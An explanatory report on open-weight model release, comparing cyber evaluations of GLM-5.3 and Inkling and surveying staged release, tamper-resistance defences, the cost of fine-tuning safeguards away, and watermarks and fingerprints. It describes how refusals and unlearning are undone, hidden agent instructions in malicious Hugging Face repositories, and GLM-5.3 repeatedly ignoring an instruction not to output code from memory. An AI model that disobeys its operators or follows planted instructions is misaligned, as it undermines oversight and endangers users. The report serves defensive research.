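In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Irregular has since tested the publicly downloadable version of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. Help Net Security reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, moving from a first foothold through several machines to the target data. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for any open-weight model.

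Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's closed model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free rival, but Irregular's independent result makes its account more credible. The results show that the 2025 comparison models are a poor guide to what an attacker can download now. Anthropic's tests differ from OpenAI's, so they don't measure how much open models improved over the year.

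This makes the gpt-oss release look less risky, because an attacker would now start from a stronger model and gpt-oss adds less to the danger than it did in 2025. For a developer with a new model, the choice of baseline determines how much risk the release appears to add. A model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be a large step up in cyber ability from DeepSeek R1-0528, but would add almost nothing if the baseline were GLM-5.3.

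Worst-case results also go out of date as training methods improve, because people can apply new methods to old weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after a material change in training methods, tools or agent abilities. Retesting can't undo the release of weights that are already public, but developers can use the results to warn defenders about what others may soon extract from them.

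### Whether other developers publish such tests

When Dombrowski and colleagues surveyed other developers in July 2025, they found little published safety testing. Meta said that it assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported that Qwen-2.5 seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects, but it apparently tested the model with its safeguards in place. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

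A year later, in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published at the end of that month, describes training versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and testing their weapons knowledge and cyber ability. The company found no help for attackers beyond what existing open-weight models provide. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

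Thinking Machines ran about half of the test that OpenAI ran. It removed the model's refusals but describes no attempt to strengthen its dangerous abilities through training, and it gives its conclusion without the scores. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, also found the model card much shorter than he expects from an American AI company.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know how often the model still refuses harmful requests, and how capable it remains, after its refusals are removed. Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, but the figures on the effect of removing the refusals came from Anthropic a month after the release. ITmedia reports that the modified model refused between 2% and 12% of requests on three standard sets of harmful requests. It did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a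 few per cent on some of the cyber tests.

### From test results to a release decision

Tse and colleagues' framework, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, is an attempt to turn such results into a decision. It combines four dimensions of risk:

- The deployment environment is where and under what oversight people will run the model. For open weights this could be anywhere, from a hospital to a criminal's own computer.
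- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. An open release exposes the model to all four types of actor at once, and none of them has to ask permission.
- The enabling capability is what the weights can do after the best modification a well-resourced actor could make.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk the release creates, and resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. If a modified model can help someone order the genetic material for a dangerous virus, the release is less risky in a country where every supplier has to screen orders than in one where none does. Tse and colleagues combine the dimensions into an overall judgement rather than setting a pass mark for each. They also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than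 a hosted one, because its developer has fewer ways to intervene later.

The judgement puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm, and the developer can publish the full weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access and takes further precautions. In the red zone, the model has crossed a line, such as a specified level of biological or cyber ability, and the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the developer can't withdraw it, and only measures outside the developer's control remain.

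Two honest teams could easily place the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues expect disagreement because developers differ in how much risk they accept. A shared scheme still helps if each team has to write down its reasons, because critics can then see whether the teams disagree about the model's abilities, the likely attackers or society's defences.

The framework leaves loss of control out of the risks it identifies for open-weight release. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than hosted release does, and they plan to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they adopt from a companion framework do cover loss of control, so a developer could still hold back a model on that ground.

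Their reason is defensible but not very strong. They stress elsewhere that nobody can observe most uses of an open-weight model, so some lack of evidence is to be expected whether or not the risk is higher. Hosting also lets a provider withdraw a model that shows a dangerous tendency. Some developers already test for such tendencies. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, test it for scheming and sabotage.

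GLM-5.3 showed this behaviour in a small way. Irregular told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did, and it used that code to reach the right answers. Nothing suggests that publishing the weights caused this. But an operator who gives the model credentials and broad permissions has to deal with the behaviour and can't rely on a provider to do so.

### The options between hosted and open

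A developer whose model falls in the yellow zone has several options that stop short of publishing everything.

| Option | What outsiders get | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | Use of the model through the provider's service | A user talks the model past its safeguards and the provider doesn't notice |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The chance to train a version that stays on the provider's computers | A customer trains the safeguards away before the provider intervenes |
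| Vetted users | Hosted access with fewer restrictions, after an identity check | An approved user misuses the model or loses the account to a thief |
| Gated download | The complete weights, after the developer approves a request | One approved user leaks the file |
| Part of the model kept back | Weights without certain abilities, which the developer can keep on a server | Someone trains the missing ability back in |
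| Hardware-locked copies | Encrypted weights that run only on authorised chips | Someone breaks the lock or extracts the decrypted weights |
| Full weights | Everything needed to run and change the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

Vetting works best when the weights stay with the provider. If an approved security firm turns out to be a front for criminals, the provider can close its account. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Vetting disadvantages small or unknown defenders, who may need the same abilities but find it hard to prove who they are.

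Applying for a gated download is a similar process, but approved applicants receive the model file itself. Visitors to *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face modelled on Z.ai's application form, must log in and accept conditions, and someone then reviews each request by hand. If 100 approved organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the file within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 20 organisations it is about 18%. The leak need not be deliberate, since a thief can take the file from whichever recipient has the weakest security. After the first public leak, anyone can get the file without applying.

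A gated download can still be useful for a few weeks of testing by a small group, if the developer is prepared for the weights to become public early. If a leak would be a disaster, the developer should keep the weights and let testers use the model on its own computers.

The two technical options are at an early stage. The first is to separate certain abilities into modules during the original training and leave those modules out of the release. The developer could then offer a dangerous module only to vetted users through its own servers. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale. It would also be hard to separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, because both require finding flaws. The second is to lock a model to particular chips, which would let the developer decide who can run or modify a copy. No one has demonstrated this on a model near the frontier. Such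 locks overlap with the methods for making a released model harder to modify, and they give up some of the benefits of open weights because the holder needs the developer's continuing permission.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can use these options in sequence. Casper and colleagues favour starting with partial access because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before releasing the weights. As early as 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

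In its July 2026 proposal, Thinking Machines gave each stage a purpose. Defenders get early access through a hosted service to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted researchers can examine its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before any release of the weights, which shows how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still respond. The last stage, releasing the weights, is optional. If the evidence at any stage is bad, the developer keeps the model at that stage and may reconsider later.

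Thinking Machines recognises that defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for it, but that each group given access adds people who might misuse it. The company recommends a stage of hosted fine-tuning, in which customers can adapt the model to their own data while the provider can still monitor them and cut off their access. The argument for this stage is sound, although the company sells such a service and so has a commercial reason to recommend it.

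The proposal isn't binding yet because Thinking Machines hasn't decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without such rules, a developer under commercial pressure can move through the stages on a fixed schedule and release the weights openly regardless of what it learns along the way.

### What the delay for GLM-5.3 achieved

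Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners worked with the model in controlled settings first, and wider hosted access followed. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework, so the company is in effect commending its own decision.

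The delay did little to strengthen the model's refusals. The downloadable version refused none of Irregular's scenarios. In Anthropic's tests, even the unmodified version took part in 64% of harmful tasks when they were presented as a security exercise. Stronger refusals would have helped against casual users, but modifying the model cost Anthropic $4,400, which wouldn't deter a criminal group that expected to steal more.

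The more plausible benefit is that the partners had two weeks to find and repair flaws before everyone else got the model. But GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed that users remain exposed until those repairs reach them. A developer could make the delay more useful by tying its length to the repairs, for example by waiting until most users of the affected software have installed them.

Some of the outside testing came too late to influence the release. The US government's CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after Z.ai released the weights, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Z.ai could no longer have withheld the weights if either assessment had found a danger that justified doing so. Partners chosen by Z.ai tested the model earlier, but such partners are in a weaker position to object than an independent body with an agreed right to see the results before the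 release decision.

### When each release looks acceptable

The releases of 2025 and 2026 show how small increases in risk can add up despite careful tests. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the leading open models of mid-2025 and found little added risk. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the stronger open models of mid-2026 and reached the same conclusion. The next developer can compare its model with GLM-5.3 and may reach the same conclusion again. Each developer may be correct, yet the best model available to an attacker improves greatly over the series.

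Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and warned that a series of releases could reach High or beyond without any single large step. The same objection applies to Tse and colleagues' own suggestion of lighter checks for open models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, an open model with a given dangerous ability falls further behind them and qualifies for lighter checks, although it can do just as much harm. Their advice to review cumulative trends from time to time helps only if the review can stop a release.

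A limit on absolute ability avoids the problem, provided the developer doesn't raise it whenever a new model comes close. Ideally, METR would have developers publish defined thresholds and leave them unchanged from one model to the next. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests giving updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. A developer that keeps to its limit will sometimes have to hold back a model even though a rival has already published one just as dangerous. The immediate safety benefit may then be small, since attackers can use the rival's model, and the developer loses customers to the rival. Few companies are likely to keep doing this for long unless their rivals do the same.

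## Making a released model hard to modify

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can count only on safeguards that are hard to remove from them. According to Casper and colleagues, someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make this harder. Its success therefore depends on tamper resistance, the amount of effort needed to make a safeguard fail.

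Researchers usually count this effort in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the training software runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, without implying that the safe is impossible to open.

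### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and by far the largest part of its training, when it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. This second stage changes only how the model responds to certain questions, so a model that has processed thousands of virology papers still holds what was in them.

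*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes refusal training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Consistent with this, Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing the safeguards from the Llama models hardly changed their accuracy on hazardous subjects. Someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model any biology, and a few steps of fine-tuning can be enough.

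A more durable defence has to target the harmful knowledge itself. Developers can keep the model from learning it, try to remove it afterwards, or train the model so that later attempts to restore it work poorly.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of filtering, which means removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

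Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a keyword list, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, a model trained only to sort text into categories, then separated dangerous biology from ordinary biology in the rest. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

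The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. This also removed a good deal of harmless science, which O'Brien and colleagues accepted because they were more worried about missing something dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons project would need. A model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no decline in abilities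 unrelated to biology.

They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material the filter had been built to remove. After up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. This helps honest users, who can otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

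#### What "over ten times" compares

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed existing defences applied after pretraining by more than an order of magnitude. On their own models, they tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing, both alone and combined with a form of adversarial training. For other methods they relied on published tests, in which defences typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer, less than a tenth of the ten thousand used on the filtered models.

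The figure is a fair rough comparison but not a measured ratio, because the published attacks used different data and settings. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are hard to compare. They also left out Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known attempt to train a model against simulated tampering, because it took a lot of compute, was delicate, and had serious problems that other researchers had already found. The figure may understate how long the filtered models can resist, since the attack ended at 10,000 steps.

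#### Dangerous text that the user supplies

Filtering a model's training data does not stop the model from using the missing information when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An agent with a browser can find such text itself, and better browser use was one of the main sources of improvement when OpenAI modified gpt-oss.

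Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped by making the model worse at using dangerous text it was given. But none of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may add little, because a person who can search for a document can also read it without AI. This is persuasive for a single fact on a web page, but less so for a novice who has forty technical papers and needs someone to explain which parts matter and how they fit together.

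The researchers also tried to go beyond withholding information by training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the invented documents were close enough to real biology to help the models guess.

#### Why filtering disappointed in gpt-oss

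OpenAI also filtered biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's worst-case tests of that model, found the filtering ineffective. The project that presents filtering as the most durable defence available worked with a far less capable model.

The details of the filter may explain the difference, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' model cards often leave out how much data a filter removed and how much computing power the filtering used. The model's size may also matter. A larger model can learn more from each document, so a few that slip past the filter could do more damage, and it may also use harmless science to work out some of what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues treat both possibilities as open questions. *Deep Ignorance* can't settle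 them because its models were small, weren't trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size.

How well filtering works also depends on the subject. It seems to work when the harm depends on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. It works much less well against tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because these don't require specialised knowledge. Cyberattacks are harder still because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge, a problem Casper and colleagues list as unsolved. The abilities that caused most concern about GLM-5.3 were of this kind.

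### Removing knowledge after training

A filter has to be in place before pretraining, the most expensive part of building a model. A developer who finds a problem later would rather edit the finished model than pretrain it again. Methods for this kind of editing are called unlearning.

The developer prepares two collections of text, a forget set of dangerous material and a retain set of text the model should still handle well. The developer then trains the model further to disrupt its processing of the forget set. Several methods push the model's internal signals for the forget set towards random noise, while keeping those for the retain set close to what they were. If this works, the model answers questions about the dangerous material no better than by guessing.

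Fine-tuning usually restores the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU, a well-known unlearning method, to Meta's Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, which is close to chance. After fine-tuning attacks, it averaged 64.9%. The model had recovered about 86% of the lost accuracy with a tiny fraction of the training needed to learn the subject in the first place, which suggests that RMU had not erased the knowledge.

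An attacker may not always need to retrain the model. Qi and colleagues examined a model that had supposedly unlearned dangerous biology and scored about 25% on the standard test. When they asked the same questions in a slightly different format, it scored above 45%. A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Training the model against a simulated attacker

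Unlearning fails because developers prepare only the version of the model they release, and attackers then change it. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, which is meant to prepare the model for those changes.

1. The developer begins with a model that already has some safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. The training software makes a copy and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
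3. It measures how well the attacked copy handles the dangerous material.
4. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
5. It also corrects the original wherever its ordinary abilities have slipped.
6. The cycle repeats 750 times, with a variety of simulated attacks.

The developer is looking for weights that are safe after an attack and useful before one. If θ stands for the weights of the model to be released, the objective is to find the θ that minimises

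a × (average danger of attack(θ)) + b × (lost usefulness of θ).

In this formula, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average covers all the attacks used in training. The numbers a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1 for biology. Without the second part, the developer could get a perfect result by filling the model with random numbers.

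The results depended heavily on how danger was defined. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go as badly as possible, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. TAR instead rewards the model for staying as uncertain as possible about dangerous text. With this change, the simulated attacker made no progress at any point in its short run.

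In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the results were much better than for unlearning. They used 26 different attacks on the biology version, most of them 500 steps long. Average accuracy on the dangerous questions rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%, so the attacks recovered about 17% of the lost accuracy, compared with 86% for unlearning. However, the protection lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A second version, meant to protect refusals, was less effective. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer from it still succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

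### What happened when other people tested the defences

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues then re-evaluated it using the released models and, at first, the original code. Tamirisa and colleagues later revised their paper to claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

Researchers repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random element in the training. The published results, two clear failures for the attacker and one partial success, fell within the range of these repeated runs. But for each attack, the best of the five runs raised accuracy above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model. Ordinary changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Another defence, RepNoise, failed in much the same way.

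Qi and colleagues also found damage that the original tests had missed. The defended model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74% to about 5%. It often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did. A safeguard that does this much damage would protect no one, because users would choose an unprotected model instead.

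Those tests covered only two defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied a common test to 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some well-intentioned adaptations that weaken safeguards by accident. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

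An automatic judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This rule excludes crude attacks, which can make a model agree to everything but ruin its general abilities. Without the rule, the most harmful version of one model answered 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, down from 59%.

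All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, but its general knowledge score before any attack was 0.18 instead of about 0.45. Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. None of these defences resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

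The defences did better against a light attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. On one model, a defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. No version of Booster did much good against the full attack. Protection against the light attack is still useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records and doesn't notice a few bad examples among them, but it doesn't help against someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

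Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens if an attacker keeps modifying the model. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes or trains only briefly. Some defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it self-destruct, leaving a successful attacker with a useless model.

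The researchers applied six of the defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran the same attack on each at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack trained the model for 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the run. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

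The one combination that held up was the defence VAA on the model Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 throughout. However, VAA also cut Zephyr's general ability at release by about a third, from 0.664 to 0.425. On another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose despite the same defence, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 during the fastest attack, which an attacker might well consider a failure.

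Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one set of harmful examples, and did not test TAR. They also chose where to end their longest run, so they can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would have lasted another 10,000 steps.

### Why thousands of steps become hundreds

The inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred. Casper and colleagues noticed this gap, and Hossain and colleagues repeat the observation. The inventors and testers are mostly measuring different things, so the gap need not imply dishonesty.

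The developer of a defence has to test it against a fixed list of attacks, and has usually developed it against similar ones. A real attacker chooses an attack after seeing the finished model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their own defence, TAR, was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training.

Averaging results across attack runs also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep only the best model. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, its average result looks poor, but the chance of at least one success is 67% (1 − 0.8^5) after five runs and 89% after ten. For the same reason, trying 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, is closer to what a determined attacker would do than running the attack once with sensible defaults.

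Two papers that both report "1,000 steps" may describe very different amounts of training, because steps vary in size. A step in the *Deep Ignorance* attack covered 16 passages of text, while a step in the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues covered eight short exchanges.

To justify a claim that a defence is durable, researchers should state which attacks the claim covers and report the worst result from repeated runs with varied settings. They should also show how the model's harmfulness and general ability change as training continues, and run the same attack on an undefended model. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

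*Deep Ignorance* meets only part of this standard. It includes undefended models and a long attack, which the researchers say they tuned as well as they could, but it reports the average of four runs. Hossain and colleagues designed a test that could cover filtered models but left them out, so their poor results are not evidence against filtering. Filtering should last longer than the other defences, because an attacker has to supply missing knowledge instead of uncovering knowledge that is already there. But the figure of 10,000 steps comes from the people who built the defence, as did the figure of 5,000 that TAR's inventors later gave up.

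Resistance to fine-tuning is also only part of tamper resistance. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run their own copy of a model may be able to bypass a safeguard more easily without changing the weights.

### What the steps cost an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly six seconds a step. Anthropic's account of modifying GLM-5.3 implies a price of about $2 an hour per chip. At that price, the attack would cost roughly $70.

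| Steps of fine-tuning | Time on two chips | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51 minutes | about $3 |
| 3,375 | 6 hours | about $23 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | about $70 |
| 100,000 | 7 days | about $680 |

Renting an H200 may cost more than $2 an hour, but doubling the price wouldn't change the conclusion. Larger models cost more to train, roughly in proportion to their size if the attacker trains them in the same way. Training a model a hundred times as large for 10,000 steps would cost about $7,000.

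For a small model, a defence that lasts 10,000 steps instead of 500 adds only an overnight wait and the price of a restaurant meal for two to an attack. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about their own result. Anyone who can manage 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill for several thousand more. Their attack used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training, so an attacker could continue for much longer before training a new model became cheaper.

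Data may be a greater obstacle than computing power. To restore knowledge that a filter has removed, an attacker needs a good collection of the missing material. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable training data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless substitutes, though nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

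A developer who filters harmful documents out of training data also has a collection of the documents an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release theirs.

A safeguard deters an attacker when removing it costs more than the attack is worth to him and he has no cheaper way to get the same ability. A safeguard that takes $50,000 and a trained biologist to undo would stop almost any hobbyist who strips models for fun or on principle. It wouldn't stop a state, or a criminal group that expected to earn several times that amount. If another open model has the same ability without the safeguard, the safeguard stops nobody, because attackers will download that model instead. Resistance to modification is therefore most valuable when the protected model is the most capable open model in a dangerous field, and it becomes less valuable once an unprotected model catches up.

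Modifying the model also has to be difficult or expensive enough to deter everyone who might publish the modified version or the data used to make it, since a single upload can supply everyone else. A safeguard that deters only ordinary users achieves little, because they would never have modified the model themselves. A safeguard that cuts the number of people able and willing to do so from thousands to a handful can still give defenders a useful delay.

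### Locked and modular models

Encrypting a model so that it runs only on authorised chips, or withholding a dangerous part of it, are the two technical options for partial release. Both would also make modification harder, but neither has been shown to work on a large model. The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so if one person extracts them and shares an unencrypted copy, anyone can bypass the lock.

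To an attacker, a model released without its dangerous part is much like one trained on filtered data, and the attacker could supply the missing information as text. Unlike filtering, this approach lets the developer keep a complete version for vetted users without a second round of pretraining.

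## Tracking copies and modified versions

Tamper resistance only delays modification, so someone still has to look for modified versions. This may be a moderator at a model hub, a developer tracking its own model, or an investigator with a file from a suspect's computer. They need to know which model they have, which model it came from, how the two differ, and where the other copies are. The first three answers make up the model's provenance, which is the record or evidence of its descent and of how people changed it.

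### Recognising an identical file

The easiest check uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Identical files always give the same code, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) shows how a hash can reveal a copy of a malicious model on another site. The security site Malspark had found five malicious model repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five had names that advertised a model without safeguards, so people looking for such models were the most likely victims. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026. That day, KIberblick found a file with exactly the same hash as one from these repositories on Ollama, another site that distributes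 models, and could make the match without downloading the model. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

A hash check fails as soon as someone changes the file, and honest users often do. Many compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller computer. The compressed model behaves almost the same but has a new hash. A list of known hashes therefore detects little besides files that are re-uploaded unchanged.

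### Marks carried in the weights

The provider of a hosted model can watermark its text by using a secret key to slightly bias the choice of words. Anyone with the key can later test a passage for the pattern. Someone who downloads a model controls the word selection and can skip this step, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights. If that works, an investigator can tell from the text alone which model generated a batch of scam letters.

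Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, put five such marks into Meta's Llama 2 7B, modified the model in ways common among ordinary users, and checked whether they could still detect each mark. They set the detectors to flag 5% of unmarked passages by mistake. The table gives the share of passages detected for two of the marks, one that the model learned by imitating watermarked text and one that consists of small random changes to some of the weights.

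| Change to the model | Learned mark | Mark added to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression does little damage to the watermark because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning is meant to change that behaviour, and it wears the watermark away even when no one is trying to remove it. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had already reported this for learned watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that none of the five watermarks was durable.

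That conclusion applies to single passages of about 200 tokens, each of which proves little. An investigator with a hundred passages from the same source can be more confident. If the detector flags 22 of them when chance predicts about five, the mark is almost certainly there.

Erasing a mark by fine-tuning is cheap. *OpenStamp* (2026), which proposes a newer mark, estimates that 2,500 steps of fine-tuning use about 60 million tokens. This would take a little over three hours and cost about $13 on the equipment that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, which were about the same size. Longer watermark training makes the mark somewhat harder to erase. In a small experiment on GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues increased this training from 40 million to about 9 billion tokens, and detection after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning rose from 73% to 84%. They doubt that training for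 this long is practical for large models.

*MarkTune* (2025) improves on the mark in the right-hand column and claims strong resistance to changes in the weights. This claim needs outside testing before anyone relies on it, because TAR's resistance proved weaker than claimed when other researchers tested it.

### Fingerprints in a model's behaviour

A fingerprint is a set of questions whose answers identify a model. Someone tracking the model only needs to be able to question it, so the method works on a chatbot hosted by a stranger.

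The simplest way to test whether one model was derived from another needs no preparation by the developer. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, then counting how often both produce the same next token. Two unrelated French coding models will also agree quite often, so the tester runs the prompts through similar models from other developers as controls. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 70% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%, chance can't plausibly explain the 25-point gap, whereas a gap of two points would be too small to show that the suspect was derived from the parent.

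Other methods fingerprint a model with secret questions that it answers in a distinctive way. The developer either trains these answers into the model or finds ones it already gives. Merging two models makes the fingerprint harder to detect because averaging their weights dilutes what is distinctive about each, but recent methods still work well. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect detection at every mixing ratio tried on one small model, while an older method fell to the level of guessing. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports recovering its fingerprint from three model families under four ways of merging, with the marked model contributing only 40% of the mix.

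Some fingerprints survive merging better than continued fine-tuning. *ForgetMark* (2026) fingerprints a model by making it forget particular things. The fingerprint survives merging, but the forgotten answers gradually return with further training. Biology knowledge removed by unlearning returns in the same way.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) has the best recent result, with 57 detections out of 57 across three models and 19 conditions, including fine-tuning and deliberate attacks. It also reports no false matches on three unmarked models, but three is far too few to show that false matches are rare. A method that wrongly matched 60% of unrelated models would still produce no false matches in three trials about 6% of the time. All these figures for recent fingerprints come from the inventors' own tests.

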